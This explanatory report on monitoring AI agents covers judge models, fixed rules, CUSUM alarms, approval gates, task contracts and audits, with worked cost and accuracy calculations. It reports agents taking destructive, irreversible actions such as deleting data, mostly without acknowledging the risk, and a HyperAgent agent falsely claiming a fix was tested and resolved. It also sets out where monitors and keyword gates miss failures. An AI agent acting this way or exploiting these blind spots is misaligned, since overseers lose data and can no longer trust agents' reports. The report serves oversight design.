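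They suggest two ways to spend less on monitoring, both borrowed from computer security. One is to record only a sample of activity, such as one in every 1,000 packets of network traffic. The other is to monitor high-stakes agents more closely than low-stakes ones, so an agent checking loan applications gets more attention than one summarising meetings.

Sampling runs works well for estimating a failure rate but badly for catching a particular run. A company that records 10% of its 1,000 hourly runs would still see about five failures an hour at a 5% failure rate, but it would miss nine out of ten runs. Recording every step in a sample of runs is more useful than recording a sample of steps from every run. If the harness keeps a random 10% of steps, it has only a 1% chance of keeping both the decisive error and the first visible sign of it, so the record would rarely connect cause and effect.

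Using AI to read the records adds to the cost. Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, says that real-time monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated system either overwhelms its operators or misses critical failures. Srikumar leads its AI safety programme, so its claims are not independent support for her article with Nguyen.

Anthropic offers an encouraging example of how to make monitoring less expensive. It uses a second AI system to detect outputs that break its usage rules, which at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. It cut the extra cost to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky.

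The same design could make it affordable to monitor every agent run, but it may not bring the same savings. Anthropic's system looks for forbidden content, which is often recognisable from the text alone. Catching a silent failure may require comparing the run with the original request or with the state of the outside world. If the lightweight check receives only an orderly report of success, nothing would trigger closer analysis.

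## Automatic checks that decide when to call a person

A human exception layer has to decide during a run whether that run needs a person. Software can base the decision on a fixed rule, a check of the system the agent is working in, or a judge model that reads the run. The Turner run and the run in the wrong directory show how much the choice of method matters.

| Trigger | Turner run | Wrong-directory run | Main blind spot |
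|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A rule on account changes fires at the renaming; a limit of ten waiting steps in a row fires by step 27 | Nothing fires, because the agent uses only ordinary commands | Whether a permitted action makes sense |
| Check against the environment | Comparing the account with staff records exposes the false name | Asking git for the current repository after step 2 exposes the error at once | Anything nobody wrote a check for |
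| Judge model | The judge may question the renaming | The judge has only an empty result to go on | Errors that leave little trace in the record |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares an action or a count with a limit. It takes almost no compute and can trigger before the agent's next step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends alerts for repeated failed steps and unusual sequences of tool calls. These alerts don't have to go to a person first. LivePlan, a system described in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), uses predefined rules to send corrective advice to the agent while it works.

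The simplest check is to call a person when a run exceeds a set number of steps. This is a good way to cap costs, but the evidence below suggests it is a poor way to find errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses 600 software runs to test judges. The runs with a mistake had a median of 23 steps, and the clean runs had a median of 33.5. A limit of 30 steps would therefore call a person to more than half of the clean runs and fewer than half of the faulty ones. In computer use, the corresponding medians were 24 and 26.

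Rules that flag repetition are more promising, because an agent that repeats a failed command is usually in trouble. But they tend to catch symptoms, since most faulty actions follow from an earlier error. A limit on repair attempts has the same weakness, and it should be well above the five steps that a successful repair typically takes.

Scope rules limit what an agent may access. They can block an action before it does harm, but someone has to decide which permissions the agent needs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find unnecessary permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of excess permissions found. A set of text rules scored 0.654, only slightly better than the 0.601 for flagging every permission, and a judge model scored about 0.695.

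Rules for dangerous actions have a similar problem. Of the 65 unsafe actions in the hidden-failures study, 49 overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. A rule covering all such actions would fire constantly because coding agents routinely overwrite files. A narrower text search missed most of the unsafe actions, probably because a harmful command can look just like a normal one.

### Checks against the environment

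A check against the environment tests whether what the agent believes about it is true. The check can run a test, reread a record after the agent changes it, or confirm that a folder exists. In the shared-folder run, checking /srv/shared would have shown that the agent had created the folder it thought it couldn't create.

Some of these checks need no knowledge of the task. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) requires every figure an agent states to trace back to a tool result it received. In the earlier hiring memo example, the agent reported revenue of $54 million when the accounts gave $44 million. This check would catch the error if no tool result contained $54 million. The 35% growth rate is harder to check because even the correct figure, 10%, would have to be calculated and would not appear in a tool result. The check must therefore repeat the calculation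 or accept some untraceable figures. It would also pass a real figure copied from the wrong row.

Timing is also difficult. While an agent is repairing a bug, the test for that bug should fail until the repair is finished, so a trigger on every failing test would call a person to almost every run. A better trigger is a test that passed before the agent's edit and fails after it, or a check on the facts that an irreversible action depends on. Even a well-chosen test can come too late, as it did in most of the software repairs that Shen and colleagues restarted.

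Some facts aren't in any system that software can query. In the earlier refund example, rereading the payment record would confirm that the payment was made, but not that the customer was entitled to it.

### A judge model reading unfinished runs

A judge model can compare an agent's actions with the purpose of the task, so in principle it can catch errors that nobody anticipated. *Failure as a Process* tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge read the opening part of a run, without knowing the outcome, and had to decide whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

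When the judge labeled a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time. But it found only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. It mostly confirmed failures that had already happened. Its median lead time over lock-in was zero steps, and it flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in.

The 82% may understate how useful the flags were. A flag counted as correct only if the run had already passed lock-in, so an earlier flag on a run that later failed would count as a mistake, even though operators would most want that kind of flag.

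Giving the judge a written list of requirements helped it find some errors far more than others. The share it found rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements and from 15% to 32% for false assumptions. For obstacles in the environment, the share rose only from 38% to 42%, because the judge can see from an agent's behaviour that it keeps hitting an obstacle, even without the list. An agent that forgets a requirement can look competent to a judge that has never seen the requirement. The list is therefore an obvious improvement, although the judge still missed most failures with it.

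Other studies measure early warning by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), GLM-5.1 monitored runs in which GLM-4.7 searched the web for answers. At least for this pair of models, the outside monitor was more useful halfway through, while there was still time to act, with an AUROC of 0.680 compared with 0.560 for the agent's own stated confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was more accurate, at 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor.

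On unfinished runs, the best detectors in *CatchBench* averaged 0.818 for software tasks but only 0.645 for customer service. These detectors mostly use a run's size and structure rather than its meaning. On complete runs, the best scores were only slightly higher, at 0.850 and 0.665. In customer service, the detectors were therefore probably limited mainly by what they could extract from the record, rather than by having to decide early.

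A high AUROC can also be misleading. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reviews recent predictors, including one that scored 0.941 on complete runs of telecom support tasks, and examines how much of such a score reflects task difficulty. Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy and fail 10% of the time, and the other half are hard and fail 90% of the time. A monitor that only recognised which tasks were hard would have an AUROC of 0.90 without reading any of the steps, but it wouldn't help decide which runs of a hard task needed a person.

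The remedy proposed there is to compare failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. *Failure as a Process* did not make this comparison, but its judge wrongly flagged only 2–3% of openings from successful runs. The paper presents this as evidence that the judge was not just guessing that hard tasks would fail.

### How many calls would be right

Suppose a company completes 1,000 runs and 100 of them fail. The judge checks each run once and flags 28.8% of the failed runs and 2.5% of the good ones. It therefore flags about 29 failed runs and 23 good ones, and misses 71 failures. Only 56% of the runs it flags have failed, compared with 82% in the study, where half of all runs had failed.

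If the study's range for early flags also holds, 4 to 9 of these 52 calls would come before lock-in. In the rest, a person might still limit the harm or restart the task, but the agent would probably not have recovered by itself.

The share of correct calls depends heavily on how often the agents fail.

| Failing runs per 1,000 | True calls | False calls | Calls that are right | Failures missed |
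|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 23 | 56% | 71 |
| 50 | 14 | 24 | 38% | 36 |
| 10 | 3 | 25 | 10% | 7 |

The number of false calls hardly changes as agents improve, because false calls come from good runs. The same judge will therefore interrupt people almost as often, but fewer of those interruptions will be for real failures.

This calculation assumes one check per run, but a live monitor would check each run repeatedly. If it checked ten times and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag 22% of the good runs and call a person unnecessarily about 200 times. The true figure would probably be lower, because a judge that accepts a run at one step is likely to accept it at the next. Repeated checks should also find more failures. Still, anyone choosing a monitor should ask for its false-alarm rate per complete run, which can be much higher than its rate per check.

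### Judges that read finished runs

Judges often miss the first mistake even when they have the whole run, which should make errors easier to find. *Locating Hidden Failures* asked six frontier models to identify the first mistake in finished runs. The best scores were 26.8% in software engineering, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% in computer use, from GPT-5.5. On the much shorter bioinformatics runs, GPT-5.5 scored 63.2%.

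The table gives results for three of the judges on software runs. The last column is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Judge | First mistake found exactly | Within three steps | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 17% |

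Finding the exact step is hard. Even human annotators usually disagreed on the step in *LongRCA Bench*, which had much longer runs. Getting within three steps is often close enough for a reviewer, and the better judges did that in almost half of the runs.

The false alarms are a bigger problem for a trigger. If 100 of 1,000 software runs contained a mistake, GPT-5.5 would flag 82 of those 100 and about 490 of the 900 clean runs. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag 32 of the runs with mistakes and about 150 of the clean ones. Neither model would be usable as the only trigger for calling a person, at least with the study's instructions.

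The study concludes that detecting a faulty run is much easier than finding the mistake, citing F1 scores of up to 69.9% in software engineering and 88.2% in computer use. But a judge that flags every run would do nearly as well on the same data, scoring about 68% and 86%. Most of the computer-use runs contained a mistake, so flagging nearly all of them produces a high score. The best judge did much better than this only on the bioinformatics runs, where it scored 80.0% compared with 54%.

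Errors are even harder to trace in longer runs. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to find the error that caused the failure in software runs averaging about 120 steps. None got more than 17.4% right by reading the run alone. Their system, which requires quotations of both the wrong claim and what it contradicts, reached 24.4%. It also tracks which errors the agent later fixed, so that it doesn't count them as the cause of the failure.

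All these judges predate the strongest current models, and newer ones may do better. But a judge that detects errors accurately could still miss unsafe actions. In the hidden-failures study, 54% of the unsafe actions were in steps that the annotators had labelled correct. An operator therefore needs to check separately whether an action is wrong and whether it could destroy something.

### A small model trained to find mistakes

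The hidden-failures study also trained its own judge, Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters. Training began with written analyses of 1,904 labelled software and computer-use runs, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching the labels.

Scout's reward is designed to counter the judges' tendency to flag too much or too little. It multiplies the share of correct steps the model recognises by the share of wrong steps it recognises. In a run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones, a model that calls every step correct recognises 100% of the correct steps and 0% of the wrong ones, so the product is zero. Averaging the two would give it 50% even though it found no errors. A model that calls every step wrong also gets zero. A smaller part of the reward depends on whether the model judges the run as a whole correctly.

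The study reports that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger frontier judges, both on held-out runs and in bioinformatics, a field missing from its training. A second experiment used Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at a task.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses an attempt | 84.3% | 75.8% |
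| Scout chooses an attempt | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The gains are real but were measured on few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks.

All of Scout's results come from complete runs. The study suggests that such a model could flag an error as it happens, but didn't test this. A judge reading a finished run can recognise an earlier mistake from its later consequences, which a live monitor doesn't have yet. Choosing among finished attempts is also possible only when the extra attempts do no harm. It works for versions of a program, which an operator can discard, but not for emails that have already gone to a customer.

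### Why judges point too late

When a judge calls a person, it also has to identify where that person should look. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) describes a system for finding the decisive error in failed coding runs. The system first uses the failed test to estimate which part of the work went wrong. It then hides most tool output but keeps code changes and any output containing words such as "fail" or "exception". A judge model can reopen hidden output when needed.

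On 102 failed runs, TrajAudit found the exact step that annotators had marked as the error in 52.0% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the best existing methods. The labels appear sound, because when annotators corrected the marked step in a random sample of 30 runs and restarted the agent from there, it succeeded every time. But the benchmark includes only runs with exactly one failing test, which probably makes the errors easier to trace than in ordinary work.

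When TrajAudit chose the wrong step, its choice was too late 81% of the time, by an average of 14.5 steps, or more than three minutes at the pace of the Turner run. Its accuracy was 54–57% for errors in the middle of a run but only 19–26% for errors in the first fifth. When an error comes early, there is no stretch of good work before it to compare with what follows, and a bad plan may not show until the agent starts changing code.

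This bias is a problem because the decisive error often comes early. A reviewer who starts reading at the step a judge flags may see only the error's consequences and correct those. Starting with the task and the agent's first assumptions, then reading forward to the flagged step, would be safer. The search for words like "fail" could also cause a live monitor to miss an early error, because the agent in the wrong directory received no output when its first command failed.

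### CHARM's attempt to stop errors mid-run

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, describes a monitor called CHARM that checks each stage of a pipeline before the next stage uses its output. The pipeline formulates a question, retrieves documents, reasons about them, uses tools and writes an answer. CHARM checks whether each output follows from the retrieved evidence (*a*), whether its meaning has drifted from earlier stages (*b*) and whether the model's confidence has grown suspiciously (*c*). It combines the three scores, each between 0 and 1, as

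*p* = 0.4*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.2*c*

and stops the pipeline when *p* reaches 0.55. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.64, which stops it. A score of 1 for unsupported evidence gives only 0.4 if the other two are zero, so no single check can stop the pipeline alone. This should reduce false alarms, but it also means that CHARM would let a claim through even if the evidence check were certain it was unsupported.

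CHARM caught 89.4% of the errors that Mishra planted, within one stage of their appearance, and wrongly stopped 5.3% of clean runs. With 100 failures in 1,000 runs, these rates would give 89 correct calls to a person and 48 false alarms. That is far better than the live monitor in *Failure as a Process*, but the tasks are very different. Mishra used GPT-4o to answer questions from documents and planted errors by, for example, replacing a document with a false one or removing words such as "possibly". He also tuned the thresholds on separate samples from the same datasets. CHARM's checks suit these errors because each claim can be compared with evidence. If a coding agent is wrong about which folder it is in, there may be no such evidence to check against.

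Mishra says CHARM sends a case to a person when the pipeline is building on an error with high confidence, and otherwise tries an automatic repair such as searching again. However, the paper's decision procedure chooses among four automatic repairs and has no branch for calling a person. The results are therefore better evidence about stopping errors between stages than about when to involve people.

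### Waiting for a second mistake

Because agents repair most of their errors, calling a person after every wrong step would waste a lot of time. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), only a small fraction of turns in conversations and agent runs were highly relevant to the eventual failure, and they tended to come late. Waiting therefore gives the monitor more evidence, but it leaves less time to fix the error.

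The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to manage this trade-off. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* applies it to agents. The test keeps a running score. In the form given by *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the score after step *i* is

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *Z*ᵢ)

where *Z*ᵢ is the logarithm of how much more likely the latest observation is if the run has gone wrong than if it is healthy. The score rises with bad signs, falls with good ones and never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold *h*.

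In software runs, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% wrong after a wrong one. If these are the error rates of a healthy agent and an agent in trouble, a wrong step adds ln(0.404/0.03), or 2.60, to the score, and a correct step changes it by ln(0.596/0.97), or −0.49.

An operator chooses the threshold by deciding how often false alarms are tolerable. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives the standard result that, with a threshold of *h*, false alarms come at least *e*ʰ steps apart on average, so a threshold of 4.6 guarantees an average of at least about 100 steps between them. With these numbers, two wrong steps in a row bring the score to 5.2 and sound the alarm. If one correct step separates them, the score reaches 4.7, which is just enough to sound it. If two correct steps separate them, the score reaches only 4.2, which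 is too low.

Once the agent is in trouble, the score rises by an average of

0.404 × 2.60 − 0.596 × 0.49 = 0.76

per step, so it takes about 4.6/0.76, or 6 steps, to reach the threshold. On average, two or three of those steps pass before the agent makes a visible mistake. Counting from that mistake, the alarm takes another three or four steps. Either way, it comes after the median fix window of one step has closed, even though this calculation assumes that software can label every step perfectly.

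The check would be much slower with real labels. Suppose a judge recognises half of the wrong steps and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. The share of steps flagged then rises from 6.4% to 23.2% when the agent gets into trouble, and the check takes about 31 steps to reach the same threshold, which is longer than the median failed run in *Failure as a Process*.

The calculation also treats 40.4% as a lasting error rate, though the data show it only for the step right after a mistake. After the next correct step, the average falls back to 3%. If a run followed those averages, two correct steps would follow nearly 60% of isolated mistakes, and the alarm would not go off. CUSUM is better suited to an agent that keeps making mistakes than to one that makes a single bad decision and then carries it out competently.

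A better statistical method is unlikely to remove this delay. When the healthy and faulty patterns are known exactly, no test has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Recognising those patterns is the harder problem. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested a learned version of CUSUM that looks for the start of a false statement within a model's answer. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens, but the detector took 11–13 tokens even on the cases it caught.

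### Combining cheap and expensive checks

An agent monitor can use the same two stages as Anthropic's monitor for forbidden content, a lightweight check followed by one that uses more compute. The result of the second check can then determine whether to call a person.

Suppose the lightweight check flags 80% of failing runs and 10% of good ones, and a judge reviewing the flagged runs has the same rates. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, the check sends 80 failing runs and 90 good ones to the judge, which calls a person for 64 of the failing runs and 9 of the good ones. The judge alone, reviewing every run, would have caught 80 failures and raised 90 false alarms. Using both stages therefore cuts false alarms by 90% but raises missed failures from 20 to 36.

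These figures assume that the two checks' errors are independent. If both checks rely on the agent's own account, they tend to miss the same failures, so it is better to combine checks that use different evidence. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* describes a system by Dubey that pairs small anomaly monitors on each step with deterministic verification and rollback. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* also recommends regularly sampling runs for experts to inspect, which can reveal failures that no trigger was designed to catch.

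A person should see any action that could do serious harm before the agent takes it, even if the judge finds nothing suspicious about the run. For example, a rule can stop the agent before it deletes a production database. The rule only has to detect the action, which is much easier than detecting an error when the agent has to use a specific tool to perform that action.

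## Where in a workflow a person can intervene

Even an accurate trigger helps little if it alerts a person too late to change much, so companies have to decide in advance where people can intervene in a workflow. OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* noted that there are often many stages at which someone could have prevented a harm. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name three main oversight practices: steering, real-time monitoring and auditing afterwards. The table covers the same range with six intervention points, each with a safe default in case nobody answers.

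| Point | If nobody answers | What the wait costs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the task and its limits | The agent does not start | A later start |
| Approving the plan | The agent may read but not change anything | A later start |
| Checking a handoff | The next stage waits while unrelated work goes on | Idle time in every stage that needs the result |
| Approving an irreversible or external action | The action stays blocked | Delay to that action and to the steps that depend on it |
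| Answering a trigger during the run | The agent pauses in a state that is safe to leave | Lost agent time, or more damage if the agent keeps running |
| Auditing samples afterwards | Nothing changes, so someone must watch for an unread queue | No delay, but errors repeat until an auditor finds them |

An agent can often wait for a person to step in. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents for real use, and 66% of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Of the 20 teams they also interviewed, 15 had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. A voice agent can't wait in the middle of a phone call, so its operators have to rely more on limits they set beforehand.

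### Agreeing the task and its limits

Wang and colleagues propose a *task contract* that people fix before the run starts. It has four parts: a test of the final outcome (*G*), the conditions that must hold throughout the run (*I*), the actions the agent may take (*A*) and the agent's budget (*B*). A run completes the task if it passes *G* at the end. It complies with policy only if every action was also in *A* and every condition in *I* held throughout.

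In the Turner run, *G* was a copied repository and a running server, and *A* did not include changes to the user directory. Software enforcing that contract could have blocked the renaming without judging whether it was sensible. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space would have met *G* but broken a condition in *I* that existing data must survive.

The person agreeing to the contract needs to see how the agent has understood the request, and especially what the request leaves out. For example, someone who asks an agent to free disk space may not think to say which folders it must leave alone.

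Only four of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues traced began with a defective brief, but they judged that a contract would have addressed 64. The second number is higher because a contract also gives later checks something to compare the work with. In the ten runs where a manager agent garbled the task, for example, its team could have compared the instructions with the original. A contract can't catch errors that stay within its limits, such as building a website in the wrong folder.

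### Approving the plan

If a reviewer rejects an unworkable strategy at this point, the agent loses only the time it spent planning. The most common mistake in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* was a flawed overall strategy, although its two judge models agreed poorly on categories this specific. In the study of 95 failures, 24 began while an agent was choosing a plan, an action or a colleague to delegate to.

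A person reviewing an agent's plan needs to see the steps, the assumptions behind them, and how the agent will check each assumption. When Wang and colleagues traced an error to an earlier step than the human labels did, the wrong assumption was usually already in the plan or the agent's list of facts.

Many errors appear only once the work begins, so a reviewer can't catch them in the plan. In the wrong-directory run, a plan to find the repository, create a branch and build the site would have looked fine. Plans also go out of date on long tasks, so approval should cover only the version the reviewer saw. If a later step involves a new tool, a new recipient or a larger sum, the agent should have to request approval again.

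In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, teams avoid repeated approvals by setting the agent's sequence of steps in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. People approve that sequence once, when they design the system.

### Checking a handoff

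When one agent hands work to another, a guess can be accepted as fact. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which HyperAgent, a group of coding agents, had to fix a slider in the plotting library Matplotlib that stopped other controls from responding. One agent ran a test script that opened an interactive window, but nobody was there to operate it, and the only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem "has been resolved", then added that "the above output is just an example". The planning agent stated that the solution had passed testing and ended the task.

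A person reading only the planner's final statement would have had no reason to doubt it. To catch this error, a reviewer needs the original task, the claim and the record of what the agent ran. Reviewers should look for missing qualifications, changed units and tasks that changed between steps. The first handoff is usually the best place to check, because errors in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline became much harder to detect as the figures became prose.

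Software can do much of this work. Wang and colleagues suggest linking every claim that a test was run to an execution record that the receiving agent reads directly, and preventing the run from ending until all required checks are done. A person would then see only the claims without a record. This matters because holding a handoff for review can leave every later stage idle.

### Approving an irreversible or external action

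With an approval gate, a person doesn't have to react faster than the agent, because a payment can't go out while the request is waiting for approval. A trigger during the run usually fires after something has already gone wrong, and pausing the agent then can't recall an email it has already sent.

An approval should expire because circumstances can change while a request waits. For example, someone else may pay the same invoice. The agent may also change the action after the reviewer approves it, and Wang and colleagues warn about this gap between check and execution. The harness should carry out exactly the payment or file change the reviewer approved and ask again if any detail differs. It should never approve a request just because time has run out, since the gate would then only delay the action.

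Gates are much less effective at catching a plausible action based on an early false belief. In the earlier refund example, the reviewer would see a correct request to carry out a wrong decision, and if they saw only the request, they would have even less information than the agent.

An explanation written by the agent may not help, because an agent that overlooked evidence of its error will probably leave that evidence out of its summary too. The harness should assemble the request from the original records instead. Wang and colleagues say that reviewers need to see the proposed effects, the checks, the uncertainty and the decision they have to make. For the refund, the reviewer also needs the facts that would justify it and the source of each.

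A second approver adds little if both approvers read the same source. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Luca Zanolini of AI models that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the models went through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. The study tested models, but two people reading the same false record face much the same problem.

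### Why a list of dangerous commands leaks

A gate has to detect an action to stop it. The safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures* gives some idea of how difficult that is for command-line agents. A keyword scan flagged suspicious actions in the 2,518 runs. A judge model then read each run in full and assessed whether the action was unsafe, necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

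The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of which were irreversible. Agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases, so an approval step that relies on the agent to ask before doing something risky would rarely have been triggered.

A simple text search misses 77% of these actions, so a gate triggered by a list of dangerous commands would have sent roughly 15 of the 65 to a person for review and let the other 50 through. The scan that proposed candidates to the judge was presumably broader than the text search, but it may also have missed some unsafe actions, so the true share missed could be higher.

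Destructive commands often look ordinary. Copying a file can overwrite a file with the same name at the destination. An agent can also write a script that empties a folder, then run it with a command that contains no suspicious words.

Putting the gate on the system that the action changes is safer than listing the commands that need approval, because no list can be complete for an agent with a general command line. If an agent can move money only through one payment tool, a gate on that tool will catch every payment. Similarly, an agent's credentials might let it read a database but not delete from it, while a separate service carries out deletions after a person approves them. Several teams in the study by Pan and colleagues restrict agents in similar ways. One agent can read production systems and write bug reports but cannot change those systems, and another has only the permissions of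 the user it serves.

Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents were clearing files or freeing resources to keep going. So an operator could require approval for more actions when disk space is low or the model's context window is nearly full.

The number of unsafe actions is less certain than what kind they were. Of the about 1,150 runs that solved their task, between 3 and 14 (0.3% to 1.2%) took an irreversible, destructive action on the way, depending on the judge.

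### When a gate is worth its cost

A gate is worth having when

chance of harm × loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of review + cost of delay

Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of causing a $20,000 loss, and a reviewer would catch 60% of the harmful cases. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.005 × $20,000 × 0.6, or $60. If the loss were only $50, the benefit would be 15 cents.

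Suppose a review takes three minutes at $60 an hour and the delay costs another $2, for a total of $5. With the same two probabilities, the gate pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds $5 / (0.005 × 0.6), or about $1,670. A company could require review of any single payment above that amount, but it would also need a limit on the running total, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise send a thousand $50 refunds without review.

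Nobody knows the exact chance of a rare harm, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide whether to review an action. Even if the 0.5% estimate were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, reviewing the $20,000 action would be worth between $6 and $600, which is more than the $5 it costs. Reviewing the $50 action would be worth at most $1.50. Only the cases in between need careful estimates.

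The calculation also leaves out the cost of refusing good actions. If reviewers refuse 2% of them and each refusal costs $100, that adds about $2 per request. The 60% can also fall, since people who face too many requests stop reading them closely. And if a fixed rule already blocks most harmful actions, the calculation should count only those that remain, which may well be harder to spot.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) gives three criteria for deciding how much monitoring an agent needs. The criteria also work for gates.

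| Criterion | Calls for more control | Calls for less control |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Sensitive personal or financial data, health and safety, legal liability, critical code | Scheduling, summaries, drafting a short biography |
| Reversibility | Payments, deleting or overwriting data, sending messages | Work in a test environment, some actions through outside services |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do) | Choosing and combining tools freely, memory that lasts between sessions, extended planning | Fixed tools and workflows, memory of the current episode only |

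Stakes determine the size of the loss, and reversibility determines how much of it remains after a repair. Affordances mainly affect the chance of harm, but they can also make an error harder for a reviewer to see. These criteria should be considered together because they can conflict. For example, a scheduling agent cannot undo sending an invitation, but the loss is usually too small to justify a gate. Reversibility also depends on the system the agent works in, so overwriting a file is easy to undo if the system keeps earlier versions.

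When the only loss is wasted work, the question is how often to stop and check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a model that schedules requests for confirmation by estimating the time users will need to confirm, diagnose, correct and redo work. In a test with 48 participants, 81% preferred this method to confirming only at the end, and it cut completion time by 13.54%.

A simple calculation shows why stopping partway can save time. Take a 60-step task at 13.5 seconds a step, with a 3% chance of error at each step and 30 seconds for each confirmation. If the person spots every error and the agent goes back to where it occurred, the best interval is about

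√(2 × 30 / (0.03 × 13.5)) = 12 steps

Confirming every 12 steps adds roughly five minutes to the task, about half for confirmations and half for repeated work. Confirming every step adds 30 minutes. Confirming only at the end adds at least eight minutes, because an early error means repeating most of the run.

### Answering a trigger during the run

Gates protect against actions that somebody thought of in advance. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly argue that constraints in general depend on people predicting failures, while monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. A trigger can call in a person when an agent is stuck or behaving oddly, even if it hasn't done anything that a gate would stop.

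For the Turner run, Wang and colleagues recommend a rule that triggers a call for help after a set number of identical waiting turns. They also suggest checking that the name in a message matches its recipient. Before the waiting began, that check would have stopped the agent from writing "Hi Alex" to Mike Chen.

A person responding to a trigger needs to see the task, the information the agent is currently relying on and where each piece came from. For the Turner agent, the most useful item would have been the message header with Mike Chen's name on it. An alert that the agent is stuck is not enough, since something flagged a problem in 41% of the failed runs from Magentic-One, a system whose coordinator checks for loops.

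Pausing the agent gives the person time to read all this, but triggers are often wrong, and a false alarm holds up good work. The judge in the earlier example flagged 29 failing runs and 23 good ones out of 1,000. If every flag paused a run for ten minutes, the good runs would be delayed by nearly four hours in total. That might be acceptable for background work, but not when customers are waiting on the phone.

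### Auditing samples afterwards

An audit comes too late to correct the run it examines, but it can find errors that no rule or trigger was designed to catch. Audits are especially useful when mistakes take a long time to show. Pan and colleagues describe AI agents used in insurance whose teams learn of errors only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

Two of the interviewed teams have a judge model score its confidence in every answer. Experts see the answers with low scores and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would discover the wrong answers that the judge scored with high confidence. The sample should also include runs that solved their task, since some of the destructive actions in the safety audit happened in such runs.

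Small samples find rare errors slowly. If an error affects a fraction *q* of runs, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If an error occurs in 1% of runs, auditors need to check about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of including one with the error. If they recognise the error only 60% of the time, they need to check about 500 to have the same chance of catching it. A company that audits 20 of its 1,000 daily runs would take 25 days to audit 500, and about 250 runs would have had the error by then. It should audit more heavily after any change to its model or tools, when new errors are most likely.

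Auditors need the original request, the full record of the run and the state the agent left behind, but those records may not exist. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that the software frameworks companies use to build agents don't consistently produce the records needed to monitor them.

### Which controls would have reached 95 failures

For each of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues had their annotator, Claude, list the controls that could have detected the error and acted on whatever it affected. Claude could list several controls per run but had to mark one as the most direct.

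| Control | Share of runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 74% | 11 |
| Task contract | 67% | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Fixed policy on actions | 32% | 3 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

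Human review was never the most direct control, probably because another control could usually act closer to the error. For example, when an agent invented a fact, a rule against storing claims without a source would have stopped it immediately. This supports using people for cases that software can't settle rather than as the first check.

However, the figures are judgements based on records. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The judge's 74% means the record usually contained evidence a judge could have used, but real judges do far worse at spotting errors in unfinished runs. The systems also included no people, so the 33% for human review is a guess.

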